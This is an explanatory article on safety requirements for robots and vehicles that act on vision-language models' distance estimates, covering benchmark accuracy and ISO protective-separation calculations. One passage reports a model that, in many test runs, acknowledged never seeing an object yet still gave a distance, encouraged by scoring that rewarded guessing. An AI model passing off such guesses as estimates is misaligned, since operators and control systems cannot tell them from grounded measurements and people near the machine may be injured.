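# Safety requirements for robots and vehicles that act on a vision-language model's distance estimates

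## How does a language model's distance estimate come to move a machine?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, which can include numbers. Given a photograph of a workbench, it can name the tools and estimate how far the hammer is from the edge. Developers now connect such models to robots and vehicles, so an answer in metres can affect how fast a machine moves or whether it stops.

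The control program of a robot arm that hands parts to a worker could send a camera image to a VLM and ask how far the worker's hand is from the gripper. If the model returns "0.6 metres", the program sets the arm's speed based on that estimate. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) includes a short rule sheet of this kind for language models that direct a humanoid robot. The robot may use at most 30% of its top speed when a person is closer than 1.0 metre, and it must stop when a person is closer than 0.5 metres. Under those rules, an estimate of 0.6 metres lets the arm move slowly. If the hand is actually 0.45 metres away, the arm is moving when it should have stopped.

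In that design, a depth camera measures the distance, and the tests so far use synthetic readings. Other researchers ask the model for the distance. A prompt in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) instructs a VLM to use a map marking a robot and a human to write the distance between them in metres at each time step, or "null" if it cannot determine the distance reliably.

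A metric estimate is an estimate of a distance, size, gap or clearance in physical units. An error in it is dangerous when it removes safety margin, and the action determines whether an overestimate or an underestimate does that. For the robot arm, overestimating the distance to the hand is dangerous, while underestimating it only causes delay. For a delivery robot judging whether its load fits through a doorway, underestimating the load's width is the dangerous error. The direction matters in practice because most of the models in *Seeking in Space* (2026) systematically underestimate distances.

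A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained to output motions or trajectories, either alongside text or instead of it. Google DeepMind's robotics models of July 2026 include both a VLA and a VLM. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Gemini Robotics 2 as a VLA that converts vision and language into motor control, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning") as a VLM that talks with people, plans the steps of a task and coordinates with the VLA to carry them out. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, distinguish models for planning, models for control and integrated models that do both.

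### A measured distance and a generated one

Lidar sends out a pulse of light and times the echo. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from a hand at 0.6 metres returns after about four billionths of a second. Radar applies the same principle to radio waves. Stereo cameras use geometry: two cameras a known distance apart see the same point at slightly different places in their images, and the size of that shift gives the distance,

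Z = f × B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and d the shift in pixels.

The formula can also be used to calculate the error. Suppose the cameras sit 5 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 600 pixels. A hand at 0.6 metres then produces a shift of 50 pixels, and a half-pixel mistake in matching the two images changes the distance estimate by about 6 millimetres. At 6 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and the same mistake changes the estimate by roughly 60 centimetres. An engineer can calculate this before buying the cameras, and can also predict where the method will work poorly, for instance on a blank wall with no features to match.

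This is why a sensor's maker can state its error and the conditions under which that error holds. The ultrasonic system that Bajrami and colleagues use to track their robot's position, for example, has a stated accuracy of ±2 centimetres. A stated accuracy does not by itself qualify a sensor for protecting people. Bajrami and colleagues note that their depth camera, which also outputs distances in metres, is not safety-rated.

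A VLM that answers from a single ordinary image does not measure an echo or a shift between images. It generates its answer piece by piece, as a likely continuation of the image and the question, and it produces the digits in "0.6" the same way it produces the word "blue" in an answer about colour. The image alone does not determine the distance, because a hand half the size at half the distance fills the same pixels. The VLM supplies the missing scale from what it learned in training. In *Ground-Truth Depth in Vision Language Models*, Gutierrez Maquilon, Hueber and colleagues (2026) list the cues as the usual size of objects, the texture of surfaces, shadows and perspective. They also point out that nobody has calibrated these models against measured distances in the emergency scenes the paper addresses.

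A VLM's distance estimate can depend only loosely on the image. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) asked a small VLM for distances between objects in indoor scenes, then asked again without showing it any images. The model still produced distances, and a fair share were close enough to earn credit. Presumably this works because rooms and furniture have typical dimensions, but a robot relying on such estimates could misjudge the distance to a hand in front of its gripper when that distance is not typical.

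Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, showed models the same two objects from several camera positions and asked for the distance between them, which stays the same from every position. Many of the models gave consistent answers that were wrong. Most of those models are small and older than the current generation, so the result may not carry over to the best systems of late 2026. It still weakens the case for an easy check, asking from two angles and trusting the estimate if the answers agree.

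In an intermediate design, the language model relays a distance that something else has computed. Grange and Glantz let their VLM call software tools that locate the objects in three dimensions and calculate the distance between them. The arithmetic is exact, but the result still depends on the software that locates the objects, and with most of the detectors they tried, the answers were worse than the model's unaided ones. If a depth camera supplies the distance, the number comes from a physical measurement, but the software may attach a correct distance to the wrong object, or the model may miscopy it. "The hand is 0.6 metres away" reads the same however the distance was obtained, so anyone assessing the machine has to trace the number back to its origin.

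### Four roles for the estimate

The same number can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what stands between it and the motors.

The mildest use of a distance estimate is as advice to a person. Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues built a prototype for emergency responders in which a small robot enters an office full of simulated smoke and a VLM reports the victim's distance to the person outside. In one version, the model worked from the camera picture alone. In the other, a depth camera measured the distance, software added it to each object's label, and the model put it into speech. People's own estimates became more accurate and varied far less with the measured distances, but became slightly less accurate with the picture-only model. The groups had only seven and nine people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a reason not to assume that a human in the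 loop will filter out a bad number, since a responder who cannot see the room has little to check it against.

As input to a planner, the estimate becomes one quantity in a calculation that ends in movement. In *See, Point, Fly*, a drone system by Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), a VLM looks at the camera image, marks the point to fly towards and gives a travel distance as a whole number from 1 to L. A formula turns that label into a step length:

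step = max(d_min, s × (label / L)^p)

Here s sets the scale, d_min is the shortest step allowed, and p sets the shape of the curve; with p above 1, low labels yield disproportionately short steps. The program combines the step with the marked point and the camera's field of view to get a displacement in three dimensions, converts that into velocity commands, and starts again with a new image. The drone carries no depth sensor. Hu and colleagues introduced the curve because they found that commands taken straight from a VLM could be too aggressive in tight spaces, but the curve cannot detect a wrong label. If the model outputs 8 where 3 would have been correct, the drone starts the longer step, and a correction has to wait for a later image.

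Planners can also use distances that the VLM did not generate. In *AirAnchor* (2026), by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, the VLM names the relevant landmarks, software calculates their distances from a depth map, and the model then picks a target for a motion planner to reach. Other work tries to improve the distances that the model generates. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) adds a component that predicts real-world scale, so that a model can draw a path in three dimensions even from ordinary colour images.

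Some models control motion directly, without a planner. Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body of a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, which walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it on a shelf. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of such models. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands such as joint torques or changes in the gripper's position. Some decoders issue a whole sequence of movements from one observation of the scene.

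No step in this chain has to produce a distance. Training does not require one either, because the standard method rewards the model for reproducing a human demonstrator's actions, and the demonstrations contain images and actions. The network may hold something equivalent to "the hand is 0.6 metres away" in its internal activations, or it may have learned a shortcut that happened to work in the demonstrations. Either way, an engineer can inspect the commanded motion but has no distance figure to log, compare with a lidar reading or give an error bound. The engineer could train a second network to extract a distance from the activations, but its output would be another estimate that needs its own evidence.

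As a monitor, the model decides whether the machine should stop. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. They do not specify whether it estimates a distance in metres to do this. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, calls the detection of people who enter the working area ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated" system.

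A monitor causes harm by failing to intervene. If it overestimates the distance to a person, the machine carries on, just as it would after a correct decision not to intervene. The timing of warnings also matters. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs on labelling scenes from robot recordings as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and found that the model with the most accurate labels was not always the one that warned earliest. The tests were entirely offline, so no robot slowed or stopped in response to a model's output.

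*SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) connects a VLM to a physical robot. The VLM fills in a fixed form about each image, including whether a human hand is visible. A program then finds the closest of 16 stored scenarios and applies that scenario's arm stiffness and speed. The whole loop took up to 1.4 seconds, in which a person at walking pace covers nearly two metres. The paper lists using a depth camera to measure the distance to the person as future work.

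One product can fill several roles at once. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, plans the steps of a task and also watches for people. Evidence that it does one well is not evidence that it does the other well.

### Hazards, faults and insufficiencies

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving gripper that can crush a finger. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A wrong distance estimate does not create this hazard, but it can increase the risk by making a crushed finger more likely or, if it leads to a higher speed, by making the injury worse.

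A safety function is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot arm when a hand comes too close. Whether a VLM's distance estimate is part of a safety function depends on how the machine uses it. If an estimate such as "0.6 metres" appears only in a chat window, or if a separate sensor will stop the arm whatever the model outputs, a wrong estimate may do little more than waste time. If stopping the arm depends on the estimate, the model is part of the safety function, even if its developers think of it as a planner or an assistant.

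A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use limits what any test result can support. For example, a thousand good estimates of the distance to hands over a well-lit workbench provide evidence for that setting, but little for the same arm in a dim warehouse.

The argument has to deal with two ways things can go wrong. One is a fault, which is a defect in a component or program that can make it stop working as intended. For example, if a loose cable disconnects the robot's camera, the control program may keep using the last distance it received while the worker's hand moves closer.

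A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. For example, the camera, computer and software all work as built, but the worker has unusually small hands. The model estimates distance as if the hands were average-sized, so it returns 0.6 metres when the true distance is 0.45 metres.

Engineers have well-tried remedies for faults, such as diagnostics that detect a loose cable or a second camera that takes over. These remedies do much less against an insufficiency. A second copy of the same model, given the same image, will tend to return the same wrong number, and diagnostics will find no faulty part. Reducing the risk requires a better model, a narrower set of permitted conditions, or a design that does not rely on the estimate. Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electrical,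 electronic or programmable systems, so a machine can be functionally safe while its distance estimates are poor. Road vehicles have separate standards for the two problems, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, for insufficiencies.

The rule sheet of Bajrami and colleagues covers a camera fault but not an inaccurate reading. Because their depth camera is not safety-rated, they argue that no safety rule should depend on its accuracy, and they require the robot to stop whenever the camera disconnects. But the rules for slowing at 1.0 metre and stopping at 0.5 metres compare the camera's distance with a threshold, so they do depend on its accuracy. If the camera stayed connected but reported 0.6 metres for a hand at 0.45 metres, that reading would not trigger a stop. Replacing the camera's reading with a VLM's estimate would not solve this problem, and the estimate would have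 no specified error.

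## How accurate are the distance estimates of vision-language models?

A VLM's distance estimates come with no specified error, so engineers have to rely on tests. Researchers ask a model for distances in images of scenes already measured by a depth sensor or laser scanner, then compare its answers with the measurements. In *Seeking in Space*, published in November 2026, roughly 70% to 90% of the indoor estimates from two of the strongest current models were within 25% of the true distance when the models had many views of each room. General-purpose models have done much worse with single images, especially outdoors.

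### Where errors enter

To estimate how far the worker's hand is from the robot arm's gripper, the model first has to find both in the image. *DepthLM* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) studied this step by asking VLMs for the distance from the camera to a single point. The models had trouble locating the point when it was given as pixel coordinates, and near the edge of an object a small error can put the point on something else. Marking the point with an arrow on the image instead raised the share of accurate answers on indoor scenes by about 15 percentage points. With the same change and no retraining, Seed1.5-VL, an existing model, went from 24% to 40% accurate answers.

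The object may also be missing from the images. In 37.4% of its test runs in *Seeking in Space*, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen one of the objects and then answered anyway. The scoring encouraged this, because declining an answerable question earned no points. Such a guess would look like any other number to a control program.

Even with the right objects, the distance between them can be measured in more than one way. *Seeking in Space* measures from the centre of one object to the centre of the other, while *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest distance between the two. If two boxes are each 40 centimetres wide and their centres are 70 centimetres apart, the gap between them is 30 centimetres. A robot that has to pass between the boxes needs to know the gap, and even a perfectly accurate centre distance would overstate it by 40 centimetres.

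The next step is to recover the scale of the scene. For an object facing a simple camera,

Z = f × H / h

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and h its height in the image in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a hand 18 centimetres long that spans 180 pixels is 0.6 metres away. Only the 180 pixels can be read off the image. If the hand is really 13.5 centimetres long, it is 0.45 metres away. If the lens has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the 18-centimetre hand is 1.2 metres away.

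Cai and colleagues compared four ways of dealing with the unknown lens. Resizing every image so that they all appeared to come from a camera with the same focal length was twice as accurate as the others. Stating the focal length in the question, or training the model to work out the camera's viewing angles first, did no better than ignoring the problem. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (Yu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same resizing correction. Replacing a robot's camera with one that has a longer lens could therefore shift every estimate, even though no part has failed.

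Objects of known size can also supply the scale. Xi and colleagues told models the real dimensions of several objects in each picture and asked about another. Open models tended to compare sizes in pixels. This worked when the objects were close together but caused large errors when they were far apart, because a cup twice as far away as a keyboard looks half as large, compared with the keyboard, as it really is.

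The model then has to write the number. *Geometry-Aware Test-Time Learning for Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical answer into four pieces of text: the whole number, the decimal point, the fraction and the unit. A mistake in the whole number can turn 0.6 into 1.6, a much larger error than turning it into 0.7 through a mistake in the fraction.

Finally, the control program has to read the answer in the right units. If the model writes "60 cm" and the program keeps only the number and treats it as metres, it will record a hand within reach as 60 metres away. Zhang and colleagues convert all answers to a common unit before scoring them, and *Seeking in Space* prompts models to reply in metres. Both are sensible ways to run a test, but the resulting accuracy figures do not cover unit errors that a robot's own software might make.

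### Measures of accuracy

The mean absolute error is the average size of the error in metres, regardless of its direction:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |ŷ − y|

Here ŷ is the estimate, y the true distance and N the number of questions. The relative error of a single answer is |ŷ − y| / y. For a hand 0.45 metres away, an estimate of 0.6 metres has an absolute error of 0.15 metres and a relative error of 33%.

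Many papers report the share of answers "within 25% of the truth", meaning those with a relative error of at most 25%. Others, including *Metric-Bench*, divide the larger of the estimated and true distances by the smaller and count the answer as correct if the result is below 1.25. This rule is slightly stricter on underestimates, which fail if they are 20% or more too low.

Neither version is a safety limit. If the hand is at 0.45 metres, an estimate of 0.55 metres counts as correct under both. The rule sheet of Bajrami and colleagues requires a stop below 0.5 metres, so an arm acting on that estimate would keep moving.

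*Seeking in Space* and *Metric-Bench* also use mean relative accuracy, which checks each answer against ten tolerances from 5% to 50% and averages the results. The 0.6-metre estimate meets four of the ten, so it scores 40%.

All of these measures treat an overestimate and an underestimate of similar size much alike, although only one may be dangerous. But the ratio of predicted to true distance is below 1 for an underestimate and above 1 for an overestimate, so a median ratio below 1 means that more than half of the estimates were too short.

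### Estimates from a single image

The table gives the best result for a general-purpose model in each of five tests. The tests use different questions and scenes, so the rise from 37% to 89% does not measure progress.

| Test | Model | What it had to estimate | Within 25% of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5 | Distance from the camera to a marked point, indoors and outdoors | 37% |
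| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | The same, on a slightly different set of images | 41% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Sizes, positions and distances indoors, with some sizes given | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Straight-line distance between two objects in indoor scans | 58% |
| *Seeking in Space* | GPT-6.1 Sol | Distance between two objects indoors, with all the needed views | 89% |

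Cai and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the image and always answers "2 metres". That answer counts as correct for any point between 1.6 and 2.5 metres away, which is a common distance in a room. It was right for 19% of points overall and for 38% on two of the indoor datasets, but for no more than 1% on the driving datasets. Several open models did no better than this baseline overall. GPT-5 was right for 37% of points and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34%.

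Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in May 2026 with GPT-5.5. Its answers were within 25% of the true distance for 43% to 53% of points on the indoor datasets and for 28% to 38% on the driving datasets. This is the most recent of these results for a strong general-purpose model working from one image, though GPT-5.5 is no longer its developer's newest model.

Models tend to estimate the size of an object better than the distance between objects. On the indoor scans used by Zhang and colleagues, 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's height estimates were within 25% of the true value, compared with 58% of its straight-line distance estimates and 28% of its horizontal distance estimates. A model can learn the typical height of a chair or a door, but there is no typical distance between them to learn. On another collection, which also includes outdoor and simulated scenes, only 18% of the same model's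 straight-line distance estimates were within 25%.

The results of *Metric-Bench* support the same conclusion. Xi and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,340 questions about 134 images of real rooms. GPT-5-mini had a mean relative accuracy of 59% for an object's distance from the camera but only 23% for the distance between two objects. People scored 76% and 79%, respectively. The only commercial models tested were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both smaller models from 2025, so the measured gap between models and people may be out of date. The low accuracy for the distance between two objects still matters for the robot arm, which needs to know the distance between the hand and the gripper.

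### Indoor rooms and driving scenes

Bhat and Yamasaki's test, ViewDiag, has 1,308 queries about 176 pairs of objects, each pair seen from two to ten camera positions. Of the queries, 941 come from synthetic interiors, 72 from real rooms and 295 from outdoor driving scenes. For most of the models, two coloured boxes on the image mark the objects, which makes them much easier to find.

In the real rooms, the mean absolute error was 0.58 metres for the open model MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 1.03 metres for Qwen2-VL-7B. In the synthetic interiors, the better models had errors of between 3 and 4 metres. In the driving scenes, the average error was 16.6 metres for Qwen2-VL-7B and 15.3 metres for DepthLM, which Cai and colleagues had trained specifically to judge distance. Absolute errors grow with distance, so the models may not be proportionally worse outdoors, but an average error of 15 metres is still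 very large for a vehicle's braking decisions.

Bhat and Yamasaki also ran ZoeDepth, a vision model that predicts depth and has no language component. Software used the camera's geometry to convert its depths into a distance between the two objects. ZoeDepth had the lowest error overall, and in the driving scenes its error was 8.1 metres, about half that of the VLMs. Its advantage is limited to those scenes, since the published averages imply an indoor error of about 3.6 metres for ZoeDepth and 3.0 metres for DepthLM.

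Rescaling the models' distance estimates does not fix their errors. Bhat and Yamasaki fitted one scale factor to each model's answers, which would correct a model whose estimates were always, say, 20% too short. This cut the error of the worst performer, VILA1.5-3B, from 15.1 to 6.8 metres, but changed the error of every other model by less than 10%.

ViewDiag's "collapse" measures help explain how a model can give the same wrong answer from several viewpoints. One is the share of all answers taken up by the model's most common answer. The other, called effective support, is

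effective support = 1 / Σ p(y)²

where p(y) is the share of answers equal to y. A model that used ten answers equally often would have an effective support of 10.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Share of the most common answer | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth (depth only) | 4.6 m | 1% | 450 |
| DepthLM | 5.8 m | 4% | 147 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.2 m | 19% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.4 m | 40% | 7 |
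| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.8 m | 56% | 3 |

Dividing 1 by the effective support gives the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole test are identical, even if they concern unrelated objects. That chance is about 14% for Qwen2-VL-7B and about 31% for LLaVA. When such a model gives the same answer from a second camera position, it may only be because the model gives that answer often.

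A weakness of these measures is that they depend on rounding. A model that rounds to the nearest metre will have a low effective support even if its estimates are good, while a depth model that outputs many decimals will have a high one. Bhat and Yamasaki also examined the internal states of some of the models and found that Qwen2-VL-7B and DepthLM each reached identical answers from different states, which they call decision collapse. But an accurate model should also give the same answer for different images of the same distance. This result is therefore weak evidence of collapse on its own, and the main evidence is the models' large errors.

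ViewDiag includes none of the frontier models of 2026, so these figures do not show how often Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would repeat a wrong answer.

### When the model can look around

*Seeking in Space* comes closest to testing the models of late 2026. It tests 23 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and many open and specialised ones. Each test run starts with a photograph from one of 72 scanned indoor scenes. The model may then take up to 40 steps, receiving a new photograph after each successful move, before it answers several questions about the scene. At any point, it can see only the first photograph and the eight most recent ones. The model must estimate a distance in metres for 248 of the 994 questions, and the true distances range from about 0.5 to 5.5 metres.

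When Opus and Sol explored on their own, about 70% of their estimates were within 25% of the true distance. When the researchers instead gave them all the photographs along the shortest route that showed every relevant object, the share rose to 84% for Opus and 89% for Sol. Much of the original error therefore came from failing to find the right views or losing them again.

The tendency to underestimate remained. The median ratio of predicted to true distance was below 1 for 20 of the 23 models, and for the strongest model it stayed near 0.95 even with all the views. The paper concludes that this bias comes from how the models judge scale. For the robot arm, an estimate that is 5% too short is on the safe side. But half of the estimates lie above the median, and we can't tell from the median how many of those were far too long. Scaling every estimate up by 5% would bring the strongest model's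 median ratio close to 1, but it would also produce more overestimates.

In a further test, two of the models estimated each object's position relative to the starting point. When GPT-6.1 Terra was given all the views, its median error was 0.28 metres. When it explored on its own, the error was 0.42 metres for objects in photographs it could still see. Terra gave a position for only 15% of the objects whose photographs it could no longer see, with a median error of 1.42 metres. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave one for 47%, with a median error of 2.06 metres. A robot that turns away from a worker could therefore have a much worse estimate of the worker's position, or none. Even the smallest of these errors, 0.28 metres, is nearly twice the 0.15 metres that separated a safe estimate from a dangerous one in the example of the hand.

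After each move, the models also received the distance the camera had travelled, to the nearest 0.1 metres, which a single image does not provide. Two photographs taken a known distance apart can fix the scale of a scene, just as two stereo cameras do. When the researchers supplied only the few essential photographs, unordered and without this information, the total score across all question types fell by 10.4 points for Opus and 6.6 for Sol. Some of that loss may come from having fewer photographs. A mobile robot can often measure its own movement, so supplying this information is realistic for mobile robots, but not for a fixed camera above a workbench.

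People also find it difficult to judge distance in metres. Annotators who looked at the essential photographs scored 98% when choosing which of several objects was nearer or farther, but their mean relative accuracy was only 65% when they had to give a distance. The strongest models were also good at ordering distances. In linked questions that asked a model to estimate two distances and compare them, the commercial models contradicted their own estimates in at most 2.9% of cases. A robot that only has to identify which of two boxes is closer has an easier task than one that has to estimate the gap in metres.

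### Stereotyped answers or missing training?

Bhat and Yamasaki suspect that models learn typical distances from language and fall back on them when the image is ambiguous. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give a more basic reason to expect errors. Space is continuous, while a language model works with separate pieces of text and learns which ones tend to occur together. The part of a VLM that processes images is also trained mainly to match pictures with words, and less to preserve the geometry of the pictures.

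Cai and colleagues argue that the problem comes from training and can be fixed. Earlier systems such as SpatialVLM and SpatialRGPT, both from 2024, learned from questions and answers that other vision models helped to generate, so errors in those models could carry over. Cai and colleagues instead used public datasets with measured depths. They kept the standard VLM design and trained the model to write sentences such as "The point is around 0.60 meters away from the camera." The share of answers within 25% rose from 11% to 82% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version reached 84%. This accuracy is comparable to that of specialised depth models, and is strong evidence that a model can estimate distance well even when it has to write the answer as text.

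Yu and colleagues agree that training helps but blame the reliance on text. They added a small component that outputs a depth for every pixel, and their models reached 87% to 88% on their own benchmark, against 73% for DepthLM. The comparison somewhat favors their method because they used the 12-billion-parameter version of DepthLM, which scored lower than the 7-billion version in the original DepthLM paper. Their result also applies to the depth map, and a distance that the model writes in a sentence does not necessarily come from that map. In *DepthEvidence*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two by converting the predicted depths into inputs that the language part of the model can use, each tied to a particular object.

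Training has improved some kinds of distance estimate much more than others. Cai and colleagues trained one model on several tasks, and its estimates were within 25% of the true value for 83% of distances from the camera but only 66% of distances between two points. GPT-5 reached 15% on the second task, so the improvement is large, but about a third of the trained model's estimates were still off by more than 25%. Xi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 questions like those in *Metric-Bench*. Its overall score rose from 37% to 49%, but its score for the distance between objects fell from 21% to 20%. Part of their training reward gave full marks for any error under 0.25 metres, so an estimate of 0.6 metres for a hand 0.45 metres away would have received full marks.

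A label such as "spatially specialised" is also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. In *Seeking in Space*, none of the models trained on spatial or robotic data scored more than one point higher with all the needed views than with no images.

The two explanations are largely compatible. A model without suitable training relies mostly on typical distances, and training on measured scenes teaches it to make better use of the image. But even DepthLM, which receives images corrected for focal length, relies on learned object sizes, so good scores on ordinary rooms and streets do not rule out large errors on objects of unusual size.

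## How much error can a physical action tolerate?

An error of 25% can be harmless in one task and cause an injury in another, so engineers have to derive the accuracy requirement from the action rather than from a benchmark. They subtract the distance the machine needs to act safely from the distance available, and the difference is the largest error the estimate may contain.

### The protective separation distance

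Safety standards for industrial robots already contain this calculation. It belongs to a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which a sensor tracks the person and the robot slows or stops early enough to be at rest before the two can touch. The shortest permissible distance between them is the protective separation distance:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, explain the terms as follows:

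- Sh is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops.
- Sr is the distance the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

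Zd, which allows for measurement error, is the most important term for a vision-language model. A designer who wants to replace a laser scanner with a VLM can use the same formula but needs a value for Zd. Since a VLM has no specified error, the designer has to establish one. Leaving Zd out would mean assuming that the model makes no errors.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO published the current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, in February 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the two documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the separation formulas had moved into Annex L of the new standard. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims compliance has to follow it.

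A more general standard, ISO 13855, covers where to place safeguards around any machine. Its third edition appeared in November 2024, and ISO (2024) lists the 2010 edition as withdrawn. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers dated 8 January 2026, gives the current formula as

S = (K × T) + D + Z

where K is the person's approach speed, T the total response time, D how far a person can reach past the edge of the monitored zone, and Z a set of supplements. One of the supplements, ZP, is the uncertainty in the person's position. According to DGUV, the 2010 edition did not describe it.

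ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) cites the older 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and because the citation is dated, only that edition applies. This should make little difference to the argument here, because the robot formula has its own term for the person's position.

DGUV's worked example, a camera system mounted above a robot, also shows how much the required distance depends on C or its newer equivalent. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system responds in 0.3 seconds and the position uncertainty is 5 centimetres. If the system reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, it will detect an arm from the elbow upwards, and the required distance is 0.97 metres. If it only detects objects 70 millimetres across or larger, a whole outstretched arm could go undetected, and the distance rises to 1.45 metres. A VLM has no stated detection capability either, so a designer would presumably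 have to allow for the whole arm.

### A robot arm and an approaching person

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop once it starts braking, C is 0.2 metres, and the robot measures its own position without error, so Zr is zero. One version uses a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds and errs by up to 0.1 metres. The other uses a VLM that takes 1 second to react and may overstate the distance by up to 25%. These figures are illustrative.

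| Term | Sensor | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sh: 1.6 m/s × (reaction time + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 2.08 m |
| Sr: 1 m/s × reaction time | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| Ss: average speed of 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Zd | 0.10 m | 0.86 m |
| **S** | **1.19 m** | **4.29 m** |

In the VLM version, the person must actually be at least 3.43 metres away when the camera takes the image that triggers the stop. But the model may overestimate that distance by 25% and report 4.29 metres, so the program has to order a stop as soon as the reported distance falls to about 4.3 metres.

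Most of the increase comes from the delay. The required distance would be 3.53 metres if the model took 1 second but erred by only 0.1 metres, and 1.36 metres if it took 0.1 seconds but could overstate distances by 25%. The delay alone therefore adds 2.34 metres, and the larger error alone adds 0.17 metres. The remaining 0.59 metres arises because the delay lengthens the required distance, which makes a 25% error larger in metres.

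The same calculation can show how much error is tolerable when the distance at which the robot must stop is fixed. Suppose that, to do its job, the robot must keep working when people are as close as 3 metres. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the system needs a true distance of 1.09 metres before any allowance for error, so it could tolerate a reading 2.7 times the true distance. With a reaction time of 1 second, it needs 3.43 metres, so even a perfect estimate would not be good enough. Slowing the arm to 0.3 m/s, with the same deceleration, cuts the required distance to 2.26 metres, and the model could then overstate the distance by up to 33%.

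The example uses an error of 25%, but even the strongest models in *Seeking in Space* sometimes erred by more. It also assumes that the model starts processing an image just as the person reaches the critical distance. If the model takes a new image only after it finishes with the last one, the person may cross that distance just after one image, and up to 2 seconds can pass before the robot reacts. The robot would then have to begin stopping when the model reports a distance of about 7.5 metres.

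Many controllers adjust the robot's speed continuously instead of using a single stopping distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard speed limit as

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

where d is the measured distance, v_h the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration and T its reaction time. Their settings for a real robot arm were a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a C of 0.25 metres. With these values, a person 1 metre away limits the robot to 0.56 m/s. If the system reports that person at 1.25 metres, the limit rises to 0.80 m/s, so the 25% error lets the robot move about 40% too fast. With a reaction time of 1 second, the formula would not allow the robot to move at all while a person is within 1.85 metres.

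That rules out an arm that hands parts to a worker, because the worker's hand has to come within centimetres of the gripper. For work at such close range, Yang and colleagues point to power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it too weak to injure. They estimate the peak force of a brief contact as the closing speed times √(kμ), where k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part. The formula does not include the distance to the hand, so if the robot is slow and soft enough for contact to be harmless, a wrong distance estimate may be harmless too.

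### Delay as a source of error

A distance estimate describes the scene as it was when the camera took the image. If the model takes 1 second to answer while a person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, even a perfectly accurate estimate will be 2.6 metres too long when it arrives.

Yang and colleagues count the full time taken by sensing, perception, model inference, communication and actuation as reaction time. In their example, which uses the same two speeds, every additional 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required separation. A developer who replaces a model with a more accurate but slower one could therefore make the machine less safe without noticing it in any accuracy test.

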